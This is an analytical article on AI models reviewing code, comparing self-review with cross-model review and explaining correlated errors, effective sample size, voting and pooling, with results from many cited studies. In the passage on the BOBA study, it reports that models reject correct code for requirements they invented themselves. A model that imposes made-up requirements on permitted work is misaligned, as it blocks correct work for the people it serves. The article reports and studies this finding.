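Dong's experiment includes both another reviewer and correct code. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote programs for individual steps of scientific computing problems. Tests written by scientists identified 81 faulty programs and 150 correct ones. Haiku then reviewed all of them eight times, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. These are the shares of programs that each model flagged in at least one of its eight reviews:

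| Reviewer | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote them | 26% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73% | 36% |

Haiku's reviews of its own code were nearly useless, since it flagged faulty programs only slightly more often than correct ones. GPT-5.6 Terra found far more of the errors but raised twice as many false alarms. It had raised even more when the prompt opened with the whole research problem, flagging 69% of the correct programs, in some cases because a single step did not solve the entire problem.

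The two reviewers differ in more than authorship. Dong's system ran Haiku at temperature zero, so its eight reviews were probably almost identical, while GPT-5.6 Terra's reviews varied, which gave it more chances to flag each program. GPT-5.6 Terra may also be the stronger reviewer. To test for that, GPT-5.6 Terra would have to write programs too, and both models would have to review both sets. Xiang and colleagues did this with Claude and Codex.

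## Models exchanged as writers and reviewers of code

Suppose models A and B each write a set of programs, and both review both sets. If B finds 60% of the errors in each set and A finds 40%, B is the better reviewer and who wrote the programs makes no difference. If each finds 60% of the other's errors but only 40% of its own, they are equally good reviewers, but each does worse on its own work.

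Real results usually lie between these cases, so we compare averages. The difference in reviewer strength is the gap between A's and B's average results as reviewers over both sets of programs. The effect of authorship is the difference between the average for same-model pairs (A reviewing A, B reviewing B) and the average for cross-model pairs. Both kinds of pair include each model once as writer and once as reviewer, so differences in general ability and in how hard each writer's errors are to find cancel out. Song's experiment measures what a second model adds to coverage. It does not allow this calculation because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 programs.

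Even a full exchange can't prove that a model is partial to its own work, because the cross-model pairs will also do better if B happens to be good at spotting the kind of error that A makes.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on contest problems

Xiang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the same 116 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. All were of medium or hard difficulty, and appeared after the models' training data ended. Each model wrote one draft per problem. Both models then reviewed every draft in a fresh session and returned a complete program, without running any code. These are the numbers of programs that passed the hidden tests:

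| Writer | Draft alone | After Claude's review | After GPT-5.5's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%) | 96 (82.8%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%) | 98 (84.5%) |

Xiang and colleagues do not calculate the two averages, so we did. With Claude as the reviewer, 210 of 232 programs passed (90.5%), and with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, 194 did (83.6%), a difference of 6.9 percentage points in reviewer strength. Same-model pairs produced 204 working programs (87.9%) and cross-model pairs 200 (86.2%), so models did 1.7 percentage points better when reviewing their own code. These data show no penalty for self-review, but a difference of four programs is too small to show a real advantage.

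After review, Claude's drafts and GPT-5.5's drafts each led to 202 working programs out of 232, although Claude had 23 more working programs before review. The format of the review may explain this. A reviewer that must return a whole program can replace a bad draft with its own solution without finding the error, so the 6.9 points partly measure how well the two models write programs. GPT-5.5 did make use of Claude's drafts, though. It solved 71.6% of the problems alone and 82.8% when it started from those drafts.

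The fixes and regressions show more than the totals do:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 (2.8%) |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 (12.3%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 (7.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 (6.0%) |

Cross-model reviews fixed 29 failing drafts and same-model reviews fixed 24. But cross-model reviews also broke 18 working drafts, twice as many as same-model reviews. Each model broke a larger share of the other's working drafts than of its own. The counts are small, but this is what we would expect if models are more likely to leave their own code unchanged. That tendency leaves errors in failing drafts but protects working ones, which were the majority here.

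Xiang and colleagues tested the effect of each review with McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where the results with and without review differed. GPT-5.5's review changed the outcome for 16 of Claude's drafts, 13 of them for the worse. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 2.1% of the time. Correcting for the number of comparisons raises this to 4.6%, just below the usual 5% threshold. The evidence that review improved GPT-5.5's drafts is stronger, with corrected values of 0.1% for Claude's review and 2.2% for GPT-5.5's own.

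At least one of the fixes changed only formatting. GPT-5.5 had put formatting marks around a sound solution, so the testing software could not read it, and Claude's review removed the marks. Xiang and colleagues do not say how many of GPT-5.5's 33 failures were of this kind. If many were, part of both reviewers' success with GPT-5.5's drafts came from fixing formatting rather than code.

The regressions Xiang and colleagues describe are mostly needless changes. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for calculating medians with one that failed. The prompt may have encouraged such changes, since it asked reviewers to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and to return an "improved version" of any draft that was not correct. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude tends to make small repairs where GPT-5.5 starts over. However, they did not measure this, and the small repair they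 cite as Claude's is listed as GPT-5.5's in their list of cases.

Review was also a poor use of money on these problems. A draft by GPT-5.5 cost 19 cents, or 31 cents with self-review and 44 cents with review by Claude. A draft by Claude cost 23 cents and passed more often than GPT-5.5's programs, reviewed or not. Claude's review of its own draft added 16 cents and gained nothing. For someone who has to use GPT-5.5 as the writer, each additional working program cost about $0.95 with self-review and $1.40 with review by Claude.

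The sample is small, covers only one pair of models, and excludes every problem for which any of the six arrangements failed to produce a valid program. Contest problems are also unlike changes to a large existing project.

### Better explanations, better repairs

Earlier research had shown that the quality of the reviewer matters. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) studied how Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repair their own Python programs. The model wrote a program, which the researchers' software ran on a set of tests. If the program failed, the model received the error message, explained what was wrong and wrote a new version. So unlike the reviewers in the Claude and GPT-5.5 exchange, the model was always told that the program was faulty.

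Olausson and colleagues compared repairing programs with writing more from scratch. On a set of interview and contest problems, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well with ten drafts and one repair of each as with 20 new drafts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it did slightly worse than with 22 new drafts, so repeatedly repairing a bad draft was evidently less useful than starting again.

They then let a stronger model write the explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained Code Llama's errors, and GPT-4 explained those of GPT-3.5. In every case, the weaker model solved more problems with these explanations than with its own or by writing new drafts. Xiang and colleagues summarize this as a stronger model repairing a weaker model's drafts, but the weaker model still wrote the repair. The result therefore separates the effect of diagnosis from that of programming skill, which the exchange between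 Claude and GPT-5.5 cannot do. It provides little evidence about whether having a different model explain the errors helps in itself, because the other model was always a stronger one.

Explanations written by people helped even more. Olausson and colleagues had 16 programmers explain the errors in 40 programs written by GPT-4, with two programmers for each program. GPT-4's repairs worked 52.6% of the time with these explanations, up from 33.3% with its own. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. The programmers sometimes wrote that they were unsure, but GPT-4's explanations never expressed uncertainty.

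### Claude and GPT-5.5 on real code changes

Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, tested the same two models on real projects and reached the opposite conclusion about authorship. Caridad works at Greptile, a company that sells AI code review. He collected 500 pull requests written by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 500 by OpenAI's, Codex. He compiled about 1,500 known bugs from developers' reactions to review comments and from the later history of the code. Each agent then reviewed every pull request three times with its built-in review command, and a language model matched the comments to the known bugs. The published results give recall for severe bugs only.

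GPT-5.5 found more of the severe bugs in Claude's changes than Claude did, and Claude found more of those in Codex's changes than GPT-5.5 did. Caridad's chart appears to give these figures:

| Writer | Recall of Claude Opus 4.7 | Recall of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Codex | 53.7% | 50.5% |

On these figures, the two reviewers find almost the same share of bugs on average (56.9% and 56.3%), and cross-model pairs find 2.6 points more than same-model pairs. The figures also imply that Claude found a larger share of the bugs in its own changes than in Codex's, which contradicts Caridad's claim that each model finds more bugs in the other's code. Another assignment of the same four numbers fits both his claim and the rest of his text, and it would increase the advantage of cross-model pairs to 8.9 points.

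Caridad gives no margin of error and does not report how many bugs were severe. If the 1,500 known bugs were split evenly between the two sets and all were severe, two percentage points would be 15 bugs. Labels such as a co-author line or a branch name identify the agent that wrote a change, but not always the model version, so some code counted as a model's own may come from an older model.

Instructions about how much to report can also considerably change how strong a reviewer appears. At first, Codex posted one or two comments per review and Claude seven or eight, and GPT-5.5's recall was very low. Its recall recovered after Caridad told it to aim for 7 to 10 comments. In one review, GPT-5.5 had identified a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, but left it out of its comments. It reported the deadlock when given extra guidance to be thorough. Caridad does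 not report precision, so we can't tell how many false alarms came with the additional bugs.

He attributes the penalty to models introducing the kinds of bugs they tend to overlook. Missing behavior and wrong data make up 35.1% of the bugs in Claude's changes and 24.2% of those in Codex's. Claude finds 63.3% of the severe bugs of this kind, while GPT-5.5 finds 69.0%. Codex makes more errors about what the code is supposed to mean, and GPT-5.5 has lower recall on these (33.9%) than Claude (40.4%). The pattern holds in six of the eight categories, but the differences are too small to explain much of the penalty. If we apply each model's recall per category to the mix of bugs in each set, cross-model pairs are only 0.6 points ahead. This is a rough estimate, because the mix includes bugs that were not severe.

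Greptile has since built a feature that sends Claude's code to GPT for review and GPT's code to Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. Still, the finding is compatible with the results on the contest problems, where cross-model reviews also repaired more faulty programs and did worse overall only because they broke more working ones. Recall would have included the 29 fixes but not the 18 regressions.

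### When the writer's errors are harder to find

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared many more models, though not on code. They studied 37 models on logic puzzles, mathematics and knowledge questions. One model answered a question, and another model, or the same one, judged the answer correct or incorrect. Their measure is the verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

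If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. This is how much accuracy would improve in the long run if the model kept answering until the checker accepted an answer.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker from a different model family, such as Qwen checking Llama. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose answers resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

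A model that gains little from reviewing its own work may still be able to detect its errors, because it may have already removed the ones it can find while writing. Lu and colleagues searched the original answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those by the DeepSeek reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Xiang and colleagues offer the same explanation for Claude's failure to improve its own drafts. Claude took 86 seconds per draft and GPT-5.5 took 39, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

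The errors that remain in a strong model's answers are also likely to be hard to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a writer's ability influences how easily a checker can detect its errors. A strong model that reviews its own answers sees only a strong model's errors, while its average result on other model families' answers includes many errors by weaker models. This difference alone could make self-review look worse than reviewing other models' answers.

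In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions to difficult mathematics problems than in those of other models. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors were apparently harder for both models to find. Without the comparison with GPT-5, Gemini's result could be mistaken for a blind spot for its own errors.

### Ten models review one another

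In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran a much larger exchange on code. Ten models had implemented requested changes to open-source Python projects and submitted their work as finished. Hidden tests then showed which implementations were wrong. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta selected 109 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct one from another attempt by the same model at the same request.

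All ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations and could accept, reject or abstain. The researchers removed anything from the project history that would identify the writer. Unlike the reviewers of the contest problems, these could write and run tests. The results were still poor:

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
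| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |

The models fall into two groups. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while OpenAI's three models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, shows whether either group can tell the two apart:

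J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1

A perfect reviewer scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. One that accepts everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that rejects everything or tosses a coin also scores 0. A negative score means the reviewer rejects correct code more often than wrong code. For Claude Opus 5.5, the calculation is 0.230 + 0.922 − 1 = 0.15. The two GLM models have a lower J than expected from their rates because some of their reviews ended without a verdict, and these count as neither acceptances nor rejections.

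Unlike precision, J does not depend on how much of the code is wrong, and a reviewer cannot raise it just by becoming stricter or more lenient. GPT-6 Astra rejected far more wrong code than Claude Opus 5.5 did, but it rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code. In Dong's experiment on scientific programs, Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews of its own code had a J of 0.08 (26% − 18%), and GPT-5.6 Terra's reviews of the same code had a J of 0.37.

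Results on the matched pairs were similar. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in 18.8% of pairs. Its J implies that it did the reverse in about 3.6% and gave both versions the same verdict in nearly all the others. GPT-6 Astra was right about both versions in 8.6% of pairs and did the reverse in about 7.4%.

Older models also judged code poorly. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT-4-turbo was the best of eight at judging whether functions were correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the tests was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

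Cuadron and Gupta also report how often each model accepted its own wrong code. OpenAI's three models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but 37% to 52% of those by the other writers. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 also accepted more of their own, by about 5 percentage points. For the remaining four models, the difference was within 5 points and could be due to chance.

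The OpenAI models were also more lenient with their own correct code, rejecting 14% to 34% of it, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct code. When they reviewed their own code rather than other models' code, their acceptance rate for wrong code was 30 to 36 points higher and their rejection rate for correct code was 27 to 31 points lower. These differences nearly cancel out, so J would rise by at most 0.01 or fall by at most 0.09. The models were mostly more lenient with their own work, rather than worse at judging it.

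However, Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer in the experiment, was somewhat worse at telling correct code from wrong code when it reviewed its own. It rejected only 9% of its own wrong code, so its J there can't be much above 0.09, even if it accepted all of its correct code. Its average J over all ten writers is 0.15, so its average over the other nine must be at least 0.15.

A model may be lenient with its own code even when it doesn't recognize the code as its own. If it misunderstands an unclear request while writing, it will probably misunderstand it again while reviewing. Any tests it writes will then pass its own code and may fail someone else's correct solution. The reviewers ran working tests in 94% to 98% of reviews, but only 2% to 13% of the test suites, depending on the reviewer, failed the wrong version and passed the correct one.

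The experiment may understate how well these models review code in general. The writers had submitted the wrong implementations as finished, usually after their own tests had passed, so the easy errors were already gone. Language models also wrote the descriptions of the requests, based on the hidden tests, and no person has reviewed those descriptions. When four models wrote tests from a description alone, the correct human solution passed only 30% to 56% of their test suites. Some descriptions may therefore allow more than one reading, and the strict reviewers may have been right to reject some of the code counted as correct. However, Jin and Chen found that models also reject correct code for not meeting requirements the models have invented.

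The same models could often repair an error once someone told them it existed. When a model's change had failed the hidden tests and the model just went on to the next request, it repaired 8% to 30% of the newly failing tests along the way, depending on the model. After a single message that verification had failed, with no details, it repaired 28% to 60%.

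## Why repeated answers from one model are not independent

If each review finds half of the errors and the runs are independent, five runs together should find 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, of them. In practice, five runs of the same model find fewer, because some errors are harder for the model to find than others, and those errors are just as hard to find on the next run.

### One chance for each error

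Suppose a model reports `public=True` in nine out of ten reviews of the document program, but the time-zone error in only one. If each review starts in a new conversation, missing the time-zone error in one review doesn't change the one-in-ten chance of reporting it in the next. So for any single error, the reviews are independent.

Across errors they are not. An error that the first run found is probably an easy one, so the second run will probably find it too. Take a large set of errors, half of which the model finds with a chance of 0.9 per run and half with a chance of 0.1. The average chance, p, is 0.5. The chance that two runs both find a randomly chosen error is

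½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41

If the answers were independent, the probability would be 0.5² = 0.25. The difference of 0.16 is the variance of the chances, since each is 0.4 from the average and 0.4² = 0.16.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, divides this variance by the largest value it could have with the same average:

ρ = variance of the chances / (p(1 − p)) = 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64

If the model is equally likely to find every error, ρ is 0. If it always finds some errors and never finds the others, ρ is 1 and a second run finds nothing new.

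The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For five runs this is 5 / 3.56, or 1.4. As n grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, which is 1.56 here, so even a thousand runs are equivalent to fewer than 1.6 independent ones.

The formula describes how precise an average is. It comes from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. If a model reviews 100 known errors five times each, the researcher has 500 results, but they measure the model's recall only as precisely as single reviews of 140 different errors would. Reviewing 400 more errors once each, instead of repeating the first reviews, would take about as many reviews and measure recall far more precisely.

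### Votes and pooled findings

A vote also depends on an average, because it checks whether the share of runs that report a finding passes a threshold. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, simulated a judge whose single ratings are right 86% of the time. The majority of ten ratings was right 99.6% of the time when ρ was 0, but only 92.7% at 0.25, 88.5% at 0.5 and 86.5% at 0.9.

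The effective sample size is only a rough guide to how well voting works. With many runs, the result of a majority vote depends on how many errors have more than a 50% chance of being found in a single run. In the example with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, a majority of five runs finds 99% of the easy errors instead of 90%, and 1% of the hard ones instead of 10%, so the share of all errors found stays at 50%.

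Pooling works differently, because a single run is enough to find an error. If the chance of finding an error is q, all n runs miss it with a chance of (1 − q)ⁿ. This gives

expected coverage = average of 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ over all errors

Five pooled runs find nearly all of the easy errors and 41% of the hard ones, or 70% of the total.

| Runs | Majority vote | Pooled findings | Pooled findings if independent | Effective sample size |
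|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 70% | 97% | 1.4 |
| 25 | 50% | 96% | over 99.9% | 1.5 |

Going from 5 to 25 runs hardly changes the effective sample size, but it raises coverage from 70% to 96% because each run is another chance to catch the hard errors. Anyone who used effective sample size to decide how many reviews to pool would stop much too early.

The effective sample size also doesn't determine how far coverage will eventually rise. A model might always find 32% of the errors, never find another 32%, and find each of the remaining 36% in half of its runs. Here p is again 0.5 and ρ is again 0.64, so for any given number of runs the effective sample size is the same as in the previous example. But coverage is 67% after five runs and cannot exceed 68%.

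A model's blind spots are the errors it never finds, and it takes many runs to identify one. If ten reviews all miss an error, the model is unlikely to have a 30% chance of finding it in each review, because that would produce ten misses only 3% of the time. But the chance could still be 10%, which would produce ten misses 35% of the time.

### Two ceilings

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive separate limits for averages and votes. For measurements of a model's average accuracy, the limit is 1/ρ, which they call the correlation ceiling. They estimated ρ at between 0.41 and 0.61, using published records of two Llama 3 models that had answered each of a set of mathematics problems up to 10,000 times. At those values, 10,000 answers to one problem give about as much information about average accuracy as two independent answers. The repeated answers were much more useful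 for coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, which was 98% to 100%.

With enough runs, a vote returns the model's most common answer, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of problems for which that answer is right. This limit is the modal ceiling. Bay and Yearick measured it using records of a very small Llama model that had answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. The most common answer was right for 45% of the problems, and at least one of the 256 answers was right for 88%. Voting improved little after about 64 answers.

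The model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems. The vote could still succeed on many others because the wrong answers were scattered. If the right answer appears in 30% of runs and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a large vote will choose the right one. But if the right answer appears in 40% of runs and one wrong answer appears in 45%, more sampling lowers accuracy on that problem from 40% to almost zero. In these records, though, the vote's overall accuracy leveled off and did not fall much.

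The same reasoning applies to false alarms in a review. A vote removes those that differ from run to run but keeps those the model usually repeats.

These records also support the assumption that runs are independent once the chance of success on a problem is fixed. The model answered the problems in five separate sessions, and its success rate on a given problem varied between sessions little more than expected from random draws. Bay and Yearick estimate the correlation from differences between sessions at 0.0007. Almost all of the dependence came from differences in difficulty between problems.

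### What ten ratings are worth

Zhang and Martinez measured ρ for a task closer to reviewing. In VerifyBench, a judge decides whether a model's response to a reasoning question agrees with the reference answer. Seven openly available models judged 150 items from the standard set and 100 from a harder one. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments.

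On the standard set, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the models and prompts, and ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The following values are for the benchmark's own prompt:

| Judge | ρ | Worth of ten ratings | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.81 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.80 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
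| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 1.81 | 1.99 |

Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for correct and incorrect responses. Combining the two groups would have produced a high correlation even if all items were equally hard for the judge, because the judge accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. The limits in the last column are extrapolations from ten ratings.

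Consistency had little to do with accuracy. Gemma 3 1B was the most consistent judge in the table, but it mostly repeated the same mistakes. Its Youden's J was only 0.09, meaning its judgments barely separated correct responses from incorrect ones.

This is a problem for anyone who treats agreement between runs as a sign that an answer is right. One common statistical method estimates a judge's error rates without an answer key, using how its repeated ratings vary. The standard version assumes that the ratings are independent once the true answer is fixed, so a judge that makes the same mistake ten times looks reliable. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, this method underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates, typically by 31 percentage points. Including ρ in the calculation reduced the typical error to 13 points, but it could not help much with judges like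 Gemma 3 1B, whose ratings contain almost no information about the right answer.

The models' difficulty ratings were also a poor guide to which items were hard for them. In response to one of the prompts, the models rated difficulty from 1 to 5, but these ratings explained at most 35% of the extra variation between items, and less than 15% for most models.

All seven models are fairly small, and Zhang and Martinez turned off extended reasoning wherever they could. Each answer was also a single verdict, whereas a code review can list several findings and may vary more from run to run. These values of ρ may therefore not apply to code review.

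### Different models with the same mistakes

The formula for effective sample size also applies to a panel of different models, with ρ as the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct.

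The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the panel of nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

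On two other sets of sentences, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But someone without an answer key doesn't know which model is best. On the first set, the nine models averaged 67.5%, so the panel was still a better choice than a model picked at random.

Ambiguous sentences cannot explain most of the correlation, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes even on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. Some of the shared errors may still be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Using models from different companies made little difference, with a correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli did not test code review and notes that the correlation may differ there.

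A correlation between errors shows that two models fail on the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined whether the models also choose the same wrong answer. They used the published results of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models on about 12,000 others. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the group of 71 and 42% of the time in the group of 349. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, the rates would have been 33% and 13%.

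Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to agree on wrong answers. Still, agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

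When one model checks another, it can miss the errors they share. Kim and colleagues had several strong models each act as judge, using its own answers as the key for grading other models. This overrated the models that were weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Likewise, if a model reviewing code misreads the request in the same way as the model that wrote the code, it will approve the code, even if the two models come from different companies.

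### Programs written by separate people

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority result. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats their experiment. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and did not communicate. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly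 more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. As Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, summarize it, the inputs differ in difficulty, and different teams tend to find the same ones difficult. If each input has its own chance of making a randomly chosen program fail, and p is the average of these chances, then

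chance that two programs both fail = p² + variance of the chances

The calculation that gave 0.41 for two reviews also applies to failures. Suppose 10% of programs fail on each of a tenth of the inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average program then fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.1%, which is ten times as high.

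Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed in different ways. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In that case, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same can happen with reviewers. Suppose one reviewer has a 0.9 chance of finding each error in one half of the errors and a 0.1 chance for each error in the other half, while a second reviewer has the reverse. The chance that both miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.9, so together they find 91% of the errors. Two independent reviews with an average chance of 0.5 would find 75%, and two runs of the first reviewer only 59%. Each of these reviewers has a recall of 50%, so individual recall does not show which combination will find the most errors.

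### Programs written by models

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students, using models from several companies. The agents wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two of these programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

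Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Each program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie almost on a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

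Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. Most of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for a single program would have been 173. The published counts are consistent with 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs, which would make any group with at least two of those programs fail on them too.

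Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with 12 models, 224 contest problems and five programming languages. They first removed programs that failed basic tests. Then they compared the actual gain from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would have brought:

| Programs in the vote | At least two models | One model |
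|---|---|---|
| Three | 44% of the expected gain | 27% |
| Five | 44% | 24% |

Mixing models was clearly better than using one, but it brought less than half of the expected gain. Mixing languages helped less, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. No pair of models was more reliable than gpt-oss-120B, the best single model.

Even programs that fail on different inputs may contain the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them contained the same error. They used the overall size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged. Test results can therefore make a set of programs look more varied than it is.

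Both experiments used majority votes, which are not directly comparable to pooled reviews. Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs, using 14 models and three contest problems, and paired some model-written programs with old ones written by people. A pair counted as failing only when both programs failed on the same input, just as two pooled reviews miss an error only if both miss it. Pairs were often more reliable than single programs, especially when the two programs came from different sources, but the gain depended on the problem, the programming language and the settings used to generate the code.

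### What a higher temperature can change

The temperature setting is the most direct way to make repeated runs differ. At temperature T, the ratio between the probabilities of two possible next tokens becomes

new ratio = (ratio at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a review has a 90% chance of turning next to the upload and a 10% chance of turning to the dates, a ratio of 9 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the ratio falls to 3 to 1, so 25% of reviews turn to the dates. At 0.5, it rises to 81 to 1, and about 1% of reviews do. At zero, repeated runs are nearly identical, so ρ is close to 1.

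A higher temperature can therefore lower ρ by making unlikely findings more common. If the chances in the earlier example moved from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, a single run would still find 50% of the errors, but ρ would fall to 0.36 and five pooled runs would find 84% instead of 70%. In practice, the model could miss more of the easy errors without finding more of the hard ones, and unlikely false alarms also become more common.

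Changing the temperature doesn't change which token is most probable at each step, although it can change which complete answer is most common. It also can't supply missing facts, such as the letters' use of local time. More random draws may produce a lucky guess, but they provide no basis for choosing it over other guesses.

Evidence on whether a higher temperature makes a model's errors more independent is limited. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which programs from one model remained too similar at other temperatures. Almeida and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which higher temperatures produced more varied algorithms, but that study did not measure whether the programs failed on different inputs. When Kohli raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.17 independent votes instead of 2.18. The added randomness did not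 make different models' errors less alike, but this result does not show how much repeated runs of one model would differ.

Zhang and Martinez used only a temperature of 0.7, and Nogueira and colleagues used only 0.6, so neither study can show how ρ changes with temperature. Bay and Yearick propose an experiment that would come closer to showing this, with at least 256 answers to each of 200 or more problems at several temperatures, but they have not run it.

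## Running the same code review many times

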